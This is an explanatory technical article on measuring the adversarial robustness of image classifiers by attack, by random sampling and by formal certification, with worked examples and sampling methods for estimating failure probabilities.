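# Measuring adversarial robustness by attack, by random sampling and by proof

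## Three questions about one model, and a small network that answers them differently

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its input. The standard case is an image classifier. If someone alters the pixels of a photograph that the model labels correctly, the model may label it differently, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

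This ability is hard to measure because even a small image allows far more small changes than anyone could try. Evaluators instead use an attack algorithm to search for a change that causes an error, draw changes at random and count the errors, or try to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit causes an error. All three methods produce percentages that have similar names in the literature but can differ enormously for the same model.

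### Scores, margin and perturbation ball

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (a list of numbers, such as pixel values) and returns one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

The model is right when the margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie and counts as an error here, as does a negative margin. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value in their formulas means the model is wrong.

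"Small change" also needs a definition. The usual one is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input $x_0$:

$$B_p(x_0, \varepsilon) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so a radius of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so one pixel can change by nearly $\varepsilon$ only if the others hardly change. In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a square and the L2 ball is a disc.

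The square and the disc are about the same size with two inputs, but not with many. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that the corners of an L-infinity ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times its radius from the centre, where $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the corners of the ball around it are about 55 times the radius from the centre. A claim of robustness "at radius 0.1" is therefore close to meaningless without the norm.

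### The threat model

The ball is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The US standards institute NIST covers the same three in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, according to the OECD (2026). The goal may be any error or one particular error. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, not the reverse. Capabilities include the ball and the number of tries.

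White-box access means that the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the winning label. The number of queries may also be limited. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access because, as cryptographers have long accepted, a defence that works only while its design stays secret is a poor one. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may still keep a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, such as random numbers that the model draws afresh for each query.

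What the attacker knows has no effect on whether a damaging input exists in the ball. It affects only the odds of finding it.

### Three quantities

The worst case at an input $x_0$ is the minimum margin over the ball:

$$m_{\min}(x_0) = \min_{x \in B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)} m(x).$$

The model is robust at $x_0$ exactly when this number is positive, meaning that the correct class scores highest everywhere in the ball. In practice one minimises against each wrong class separately and keeps the lowest result, so a ten-class problem takes nine minimisations per image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that solving each minimisation exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

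The failure probability replaces "worst" with "how often". It needs a distribution $D$ over perturbed inputs, with density $p(x)$:

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x_0) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[m(x) \le 0\right] = \int \mathbf{1}[m(x) \le 0]\, p(x)\, dx.$$

Webb and colleagues proposed this integral as a measure of robustness. They objected to worst-case testing because a yes-or-no test gives no further information about how fragile a network is once one counterexample is found, and because most applications can tolerate some risk. A carmaker, for example, will almost certainly never train a vision network that makes no mistakes, but it still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to ship. Probabilistic robustness is one minus the failure probability, and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 229 trained models. The evaluator chooses the distribution, commonly uniform over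 the ball, and a different choice can give a very different number.

Lastly there is the proven lower bound, a number $L(x_0)$ that some program computes together with a guarantee that

$$L(x_0) \le m_{\min}(x_0).$$

If $L(x_0)$ is positive, the minimum margin is positive too, and the program has certified the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual way to compute such a number. The program replaces the complicated set of outputs that the network can reach from the ball with a simpler set that contains it. If the margins are positive on all of the simpler set, they are positive for the network throughout the ball. If $L(x_0)$ is zero or below, an incomplete verifier, one that may return "unknown", has not settled whether the input is robust. $L$ depends on both the program and the model, whereas the minimum margin and the failure probability depend only on the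 model once the ball and the distribution are fixed.

### The two-input network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how far these quantities can come apart. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where ReLU keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. The correct class has a constant score $c$ and the wrong class scores $h_1 + h_2$, so the margin is

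$$m(x) = c - h_1 - h_2.$$

The clean input is $(0,0)$, and the ball is the L-infinity ball of radius 1, the square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1. The two hidden units come from an example that Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) use in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* to explain a verifier called DeepPoly. Toy networks of this size are common in the field. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) has one, and so does *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), whose margin is also a constant minus two hidden units.

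To find the minimum margin, look at how large $h_1 + h_2$ can get. There are three cases.

- Where $x_1 \ge |x_2|$, both units are active and the sum is $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$.
- Where $|x_2| > |x_1|$, only one unit is active and the sum is $x_1 + |x_2|$.
- Where $x_1 \le -|x_2|$, neither is active and the sum is 0.

None of these exceeds 2 on the square, and the sum equals 2 along the whole right-hand edge, $x_1 = 1$, so the minimum margin is $c - 2$.

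Set $c = 1.9$. The margin at the clean input is a comfortable 1.9, but the minimum margin is −0.1, so the model is not robust at this input. The failing region is the part of the square where $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.9$. It contains every point with $x_1 \ge 0.95$, a strip 0.05 wide and 2 high, with area 0.1. It also contains two small triangles to the left of the strip, in the top and bottom corners, where $x_1 + |x_2| \ge 1.9$ although $x_1 < 0.95$. Each triangle has two sides of length 0.05 meeting at a right angle, and so an area of 0.00125. Altogether:

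$$0.05 \times 2 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05^2 = 0.1025.$$

The square has area 4, and $0.1025/4 = 0.025625$. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the square makes the model err 2.56% of the time.

With $c = 3$ the minimum margin is 1 and nothing in the square fails.

| | $c = 1.9$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the clean input | 1.9 | 3 |
| Minimum margin over the square | −0.1 | 1 |
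| Robust at the clean input? | no | yes |
| Failing area, out of 4 | 0.1025 | 0 |
| Failure probability, uniform draws | 2.56% | 0% |

On a test set containing only this input, with $c = 1.9$, the robust accuracy is exactly 0% and the probabilistic robustness is exactly 97.44%. Which figure matters depends on whether an opponent chooses the perturbations or they arise by chance.

The results also depend on the choice of ball. If the L2 disc of radius 1 replaces the square, the minimum margin stays at −0.1, at the point $(1, 0)$, but the failure probability drops to about 0.67%, because the disc excludes the corners and most of the strip. With either ball, there are no failures if the radius is below 0.95. So 0.95 is the distance to the nearest failing point, and some authors report that distance instead of a margin. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang,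 Ai and colleagues, 2024) states its bounds in terms of this distance, with an attack giving an upper bound and an incomplete verifier a lower one. However, its formal definition of the upper bound is too strong, because it requires the model to err on every change larger than the upper radius. The small network is a counterexample, since at $(-1, 0)$, a distance of 1 from the clean input, the margin is still 1.9.

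### Which way each measurement errs

An attack returns some point $x'$ in the ball. The margin there cannot be lower than the minimum, so for every input

$$L(x_0) \;\le\; m_{\min}(x_0) \;\le\; m(x').$$

Either bound can be far from the true margin. With $c = 1.9$, a gradient attack that starts at exactly $(0,0)$ can stall there and return a margin of 1.9. With $c = 3$, a crude verifier can return a lower bound of −1 when the true margin is 1.

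Now count, over a test set, the inputs for which each of the three numbers is positive. The counts keep the same order:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Maleki and Adibi write this chain with strict "less than" signs, but the figures can be equal. Evaluators hope for this result, which occurs when the verifier finds a proof for every robust input and the attack finds a failure for every non-robust one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack lowers the right-hand figure and so tightens the bound. A better verifier raises the left-hand figure.

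Chiu and colleagues tested an image network with 2.47 million parameters on 200 images, with an L2 radius of 8/255. Their verifier certified 63.5% of the images, and 72.5% survived PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients. The true robust accuracy on those images is therefore between 127 and 145 out of 200. The 18 images that survived PGD but weren't certified are undecided, and a different attack might still succeed on them, so high accuracy under attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. An earlier verifier, α-CROWN, certified only 2.5% of the same images on the same network because its proof technique was much looser, so low certified accuracy is also weak evidence that a model is fragile.

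Researchers can also use the ordering to check their own work. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports running AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, against models with certificates. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every radius. If it had been lower, there would have been a bug somewhere. Passing the check proves little, though, because a weak attack would pass it too.

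All of this assumes that the figures describe the same inputs, norm, radius and denominator, which they often don't. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets accuracy under an L-infinity attack beside certified accuracy for an L2 ball with the same numerical radius. It also computes the attacked figure only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and fairly calls the comparison a consistency check, but the two figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same value. Papers also use the same term for different measurements. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier proved robust, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*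 (2023), the phrase means the share that survived a fixed set of attacks, which is an upper bound.

Some certificates hold only with high probability. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. It estimates its guarantee from a finite number of those copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user chooses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore calls its measured figure "approximate certified accuracy".

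Random sampling belongs on the right-hand side of the chain, with the attacks. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 perturbed inputs from the ball, sees no error and marks the input as robust. Points the evaluator did not draw may still cause errors. On the small network with $c = 1.9$, 100 uniform draws have a $0.974375^{100}$, or about 7.5%, chance of all missing the failing region, and ten draws have a 77% chance. The share of test inputs that survive random draws is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and usually a loose one. Carlini and colleagues treat random noise as one more attack, to run with at least 10,000 draws per input, and expect it to succeed less often than a white-box attack. They also calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault.

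An estimate of the failure probability from the same draws can be too high or too low by chance. For example, zero errors in 100 draws gives an estimate of zero, even though the input's real failure probability may be 2.56%. Webb and colleagues note that one observed violation proves that violations exist, while a run without any supports only a statistical statement.

Even knowing that the failure probability is exactly zero would not quite prove that a model is robust. When $c = 2$ in the small network, the margin is zero along the right-hand edge of the square, so the model is not robust, but the edge has no area and uniform draws land on it with probability zero. If the distribution covers the whole ball, ties like this are the only way a model can have zero failure probability without being robust. The network's scores vary continuously, so a point with a negative margin always has failing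 neighbours that together fill some area, though that area may be far too small for any practical number of draws to hit.

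## Why random perturbations miss what an attack finds

In the two-input network with $c = 1.9$, an attacker must move the input 95% of the way to the edge of the ball to make the model err, yet 2.56% of uniform draws cause an error. With thousands of inputs, by contrast, an attacker can sometimes make a model err using a twentieth of the allowed change, even though a million random draws cause no errors.

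### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 input values. Take two of the classes and a model whose margin is a plain weighted sum of those values,

$$m(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i,$$

where every weight $w_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation ball is the L-infinity ball of radius $e$.

The attacker's best move is to shift every input by the full $e$ against the sign of its weight. Each shift reduces the margin by $e$, so the margin falls by $3072e$ in total.

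Random noise moves each input by an independent amount, uniform between $-e$ and $e$. Some of these moves lower the margin, others raise it, and most of the effect cancels. The variance of each move is $e^2/3$, and the variances of independent moves add up, so the margin shifts with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3072 \times e^2/3} = 32e.$$

Suppose the margin at the clean image is $160e$. An attacker needs $160/3072$, or 5.2%, of the permitted change on each input to cause an error. Random noise has to land at least five standard deviations in the wrong direction. A sum of so many small independent terms is very nearly normal, so this happens about once in 3.5 million draws. An evaluator who runs the 10,000 draws per image that Carlini and colleagues recommend has a 0.3% chance of seeing even one error.

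With $n$ inputs, the worst shift is $ne$ and the standard deviation is $e\sqrt{n/3}$, so the worst shift is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations. That is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the margin stays at five standard deviations, the larger image is no easier to break with random noise, but an attacker needs a smaller share of the budget, only 0.74%. The worst-case part of this calculation goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which pointed out that many changes, each too small to matter, can add up to a large change in a linear model's output.

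The gap depends partly on the weights being equal. If the model puts all its weight on one of the 3,072 inputs, the gap closes. With a margin of $0.8e$ and a single weight of 1, the attacker needs 80% of the budget and uniform noise causes an error in 10% of draws. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers the cases in between. For uniform L-infinity noise, the gap between random and worst-case robustness scales with the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This factor is 1 for a model that uses a single input and $\sqrt{n}$ for one that uses all inputs equally. For a weight vector in a random direction, it tends to about $0.8\sqrt{n}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10. So the raw input count overstates the gap for a model that ignores most of its input.

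### The theorem for random and semi-random noise

In L2 distance, the shortest change that removes the margin of $160e$ runs along the weight vector and has length $160e/\sqrt{3072}$, about $2.9e$. A typical noise vector from the ball is eleven times as long, at $32e$. But only its component along the weight vector affects the margin, and that component has a standard deviation of $0.58e$.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved for linear classifiers that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers and to semi-random noise, where an attacker searches for the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional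 subspace $S$ of the input space. With $m = 1$ the attacker can choose only how far to go along one random direction, and with $m = d$ the attack is unrestricted.

Write $r^*$ for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label and $r_S^*$ for the smallest one inside $S$. Then, with high probability and up to constants,

$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

In a linear two-class model, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. If the perturbation must lie in a subspace $S$, the margin is instead divided by the length of the weight vector's projection onto $S$. When $S$ is a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, the projection has on average a fraction $m/d$ of the weight vector's squared length. Its length is therefore about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times that of the full vector, so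 the perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long to reach the boundary.

At $m = 1$ and $d = 3072$ the factor is 55. At $m = 0.01d$, about 31 dimensions, it falls to 10. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can therefore succeed with a perturbation that may be too small to see. For large subspaces, with $m \ge 250$, the constants that Fawzi and colleagues plot put the perturbation's length within about 15% of the formula's value. The spread is much wider for a single random direction, because some directions run nearly parallel to the boundary and hardly ever reach it.

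Deep networks have curved boundaries, and for them the theorem needs a condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature $\kappa$ is one over the smallest such radius, taken over all boundary points and both sides. The theorem then requires, for every class whose boundary is reasonably near the input,

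$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $r^k$ is the smallest perturbation that reaches class $k$ and $\zeta_2$ is a constant that is never below 1 and approaches 1 for large $m$. In words, the balls must have a radius of at least $5d/m$ times the distance to the boundary. That is 500 times for $m = 0.01d$ and more than 15,000 times for a single random direction in CIFAR-10.

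This curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the decision boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries were close to flat in these slices, except at junctions where the boundaries of different classes meet. The condition does not cover those junctions. A curvature estimate from one set of slices satisfied the condition at $m = 0.001d$. For one random direction in a model with 150,528 inputs, the requirement is about 150 times stricter, so the slices support the semi-random result better than the purely random one.

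Their main experiment tested the formula on four networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation in the whole space and in a random subspace, and compared the ratio of the two sizes with $\sqrt{d/m}$. For subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The fit is remarkably close given that the networks are far from linear, though the tabulated tests stop well short of $m = 1$.

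Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, repeated the test with PGD on newer networks, up to a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They measured the attack's success rate at many radii and subspace sizes. With an L2 limit, the success curves for different subspaces nearly coincided after the radius was multiplied by $\sqrt{m/d}$, as the theorem predicts. With an L-infinity limit, the multiplier that aligned the curves was $m/d$. Under that limit, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the pixel values needs a radius about 100 times larger than one who controls them all, compared with 10 times larger under the L2 rule.

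In the linear example, changing $m$ inputs by $e$ each lowers the margin by $me$, so an attacker who controls any 160 of the 3,072 inputs can erase a margin of $160e$. This matters for threat models in which the attacker can reach only some of the sensors. Godfrey and colleagues found that restricting the attacker made a large difference only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the dimensions.

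### Random draws on trained networks

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested random perturbations on images that a gradient attack could cause a classifier to misclassify. For each image, they recorded the L2 length of the smallest successful attack perturbation, then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times that length. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 draws caused an error. They split the first three datasets into two-class problems, and the figures for those datasets are medians over the problems.

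| Test images | Inputs | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

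An evaluator who drew 2,000 random samples from a ball twice the size of a known successful attack would have judged more than 99.6% of the vulnerable images robust. Noise did worst on ImageNet, which has by far the most inputs, but its networks and number of classes also differ.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the input. If the draws are uniform over an L2 ball of radius $R \ge r$ in $n$ dimensions, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

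$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and $R = 2r$ this is below $10^{-192}$. At $R = 10r$ it is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 draws should find an error on at most 0.02% of images, but in the experiment they found one on 40.57%. The networks fail in noise far more often than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. The boundaries may bend towards the image at that range. The attack, which searched along one gradient direction, may also have missed closer errors. If the true distance were half the measured one, the bound at the same noise level would rise to about 1% per draw. The experiment confirms that noise is a poor way to find errors, but the exponential formula is not a reliable guide to how often noise will find them on a real network.

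Researchers disagree about whether high dimension causes adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they exist because the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of inputs, and demonstrates this with images that have only two degrees of freedom. That is right about why adversarial examples exist, but dimension still explains why random sampling misses a boundary that is already close. This explanation holds only if the margin is large enough. Sutton and colleagues give a counterexample in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, so random noise keeps causing errors at a steady rate.

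### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If noise does cause errors at a measurable rate, how close must the nearest error be? For a linear model the answer is exact. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input, let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

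$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$. The nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. With three inputs, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, so an error at 0.23 is unsurprising. With 3,072 inputs, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

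To see whether trained networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues increased the noise added to each test image until the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed images that an attack generates. Its errors were further away than predicted. PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so some of those departures may be smaller than they look.

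Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any model. If the model errs on a share $\mu < \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The distance equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space, as they do for a linear model, and is smaller for any other shape with the same probability. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had looked for a similar geometric explanation on a simple artificial dataset. An exact theorem is also possible for real photographs, because the Gaussian noise added to them has a known distribution. Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that five networks were close to the theoretical limit.

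The theorem bounds the distance from noisy copies to the nearest error, but an evaluator usually wants to know that distance for the clean image. The error rate alone barely constrains it. For example, a model could be right everywhere within distance 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it would err on about 1% of noisy copies, just like the linear model above. A typical noisy copy would lie less than 0.2 from an error, consistent with the theorem, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times further than the linear formula gives. Real networks rarely look like this, but that is an empirical finding about their boundaries and doesn't follow from the theorem.

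Errors can also be much closer than the flat-boundary formula predicts. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that class. But an attack free to aim at any class found an error at 0.024 that the poodle errors had not indicated. There, the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

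A run with no errors supports even less. Ten thousand draws without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least $3.4\sigma$ away. If it isn't flat, the error rate doesn't imply a minimum distance, because a tiny pocket of errors right beside the image would add almost nothing to it. Even with a flat boundary, plain sampling can't establish large distances. Ford and colleagues calculate that under very heavy noise, at $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Special methods can estimate probabilities that small, but converting them to distances still depends on the shape of the boundary. Randomized smoothing uses a similar formula to obtain a proof, but the proof applies to a noise-averaged version of the model that replaces the original.

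Noise tests take little compute and can flag suspicious defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to resist attacks only because they made the model's gradients useless, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the warning can be false. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small L-infinity changes but scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to threshold its pixels, turning greys into black or white, so its boundary was far from flat.

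Training on noise has given mixed results. Ford and colleagues report that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues, using smaller two-class CIFAR-10 networks, found that it greatly reduced accuracy without significantly reducing vulnerability.

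## Estimating the failure probability by sampling

Random sampling can estimate how often a model fails when no attacker chooses the perturbation, though it rarely finds the nearest error. The evaluator picks a distribution of perturbations, decides what failure probability the application can tolerate, draws samples and reports an interval for the model's failure probability. Plain sampling is enough when failures are fairly common, but very rare failures require too many draws, so evaluators use methods that steer the samples towards low margins.

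### Choosing the distribution and the tolerance

A failure probability can only be interpreted if the input distribution is known. In the two-input network with $c = 1.9$, replacing uniform draws from the square with Gaussian noise of the same variance per input raises the failure probability from 2.56% to 5.7%, because some of the noise lands outside the square, where failures are more common.

The uniform distribution over a ball is used by convention, though few real disturbances change every pixel independently. In high dimensions, it also puts nearly all samples close to the ball's surface. With 3,072 inputs, a uniform draw from an L2 ball has a chance of only $0.99^{3072}$, about 4 in 100 trillion, of landing more than 1% of the radius inside the surface, so sampling almost never tests smaller noise.

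For disturbances that arise by chance, it is better to model the process that causes them. In *PRoA*, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) give the example of a car's camera that shakes on a bumpy road and produces rotated or blurred pictures. They draw a rotation angle or blur width at random and apply it to the whole image. Such a change can be very large in L-infinity distance even when a person can still easily recognise the picture. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) also drop the fixed starting image. They draw pairs of inputs from the real-world distribution, keep the pairs that lie close together, and require the model's outputs to be similarly close with high probability. If the real distribution is unknown, they suggest using a standard one, but the result then describes that distribution rather than the real one.

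The tolerance depends on the application and largely determines the number of draws. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend use 5% throughout and call it widely accepted in practice. That rate might be acceptable for sorting personal photographs, but a vision system that processes many frames a second would soon fail.

The evaluator must also decide whether the tolerance applies to each input or to the average. An average failure probability of 0.1% over 1,000 images could mean that every image fails once in 1,000 draws, or that one image always fails and the rest never do. Webb and colleagues measure each input separately, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends their measure to a whole classifier. A report is more useful if it gives both the average and the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance.

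### Plain Monte Carlo and its interval

Plain Monte Carlo draws $N$ independent perturbations, counts the $k$ that cause an error, and estimates the failure probability as $k/N$. If the true value is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

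With 10,000 draws and no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million draws per image, again with no failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 in both figures.

If some draws fail, the evaluator needs an interval that works for small failure counts. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 3 failures in 10,000 draws it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 in 10,000, and after no failures it has zero width. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies trained by reinforcement learning, rejects it for this reason and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval is calculated from the binomial distribution and contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence, for any number of independent draws. For 3 failures in 10,000 it runs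 from 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000.

The standard two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% error equally between the two ends, so after 10,000 draws without a failure its upper limit is 3.7 in 10,000, rather than the one-sided limit of 3 in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is then zero, so a run without failures cannot show that failures exist but are rare.

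These guarantees apply to one input and a number of draws fixed in advance. If an evaluator computes 95% upper bounds for 1,000 images, as many as 50 can be expected to be too low. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 at once, the evaluator can compute each bound at 99.995% confidence, which raises the bound after 10,000 draws without a failure to 9.9 in 10,000. An evaluator who keeps sampling until the interval looks good also loses the stated confidence, unless the method allows for early stopping.

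Estimating a small probability $p$ takes more draws than bounding it. With $N$ draws, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about $100/p$ draws. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ takes $10^{r+2}$ draws. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes 100 million draws for each image.

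### Multi-level splitting, step by step

Adaptive multi-level splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. A random draw may almost never have a negative margin, but one draw in ten has a margin in the lowest tenth, and small moves from those points can lead to lower margins still. Kahn and Harris described the basic idea in 1951 for particles passing through matter, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

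1. Draw $N$ points from the chosen distribution, for example 10,000, and compute their margins.
2. Set a level at the 10% quantile, the margin that a tenth of the points reach or fall below. If this is negative, set the level to zero.
3. Record the share of points at or below the level. This is 10% in every round except the last, when it can be higher.
4. Discard the points above the level and refill the set to $N$ by copying survivors at random.
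5. Move each copy with $M$ Metropolis–Hastings steps. In each step, propose a small random move and accept it if the new point is still in the ball and its margin is still at or below the level. Otherwise leave the point where it is.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new points. Stop once a level of zero has been reached and its share recorded.

The estimate is the product of the recorded shares,

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \hat P_1 \times \hat P_2 \times \cdots \times \hat P_K,$$

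because each share estimates the probability of reaching one level given that a point has reached the level before. The acceptance rule in step 5 is for a uniform distribution. For other distributions it also depends on the ratio of the densities at the two points. The moves are necessary because step 4 leaves about ten copies of every survivor. After enough moves, the copies should be spread over the region below the level as if freshly drawn from it.

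On the two-input network with $c = 1.9$, two rounds are enough. A tenth of the square has a margin of 0.266 or less, so the first level is 0.266. After copying and moving, the points are spread over that tenth, which has an area of 0.4. The failing region has an area of 0.1025, so it contains 25.6% of them. The 10% quantile of the margin is now negative, so the level becomes zero and the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.256$, or 2.56%.

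Splitting saves more evaluations of the model as failures become rarer. If the recorded fraction is 10% in each of six rounds and 40% in a seventh, the estimated failure probability is 4 in 10 million. With 10,000 points and 1,000 moves each, the six rounds of moves take 60 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need 250 million for a 10% error. At a probability of $10^{-12}$, splitting needs 110 million evaluations and plain sampling needs 100 trillion. But at a probability of 1%, plain sampling needs only 10,000 evaluations and splitting needs about 10 million, so it makes sense to start with a plain run.

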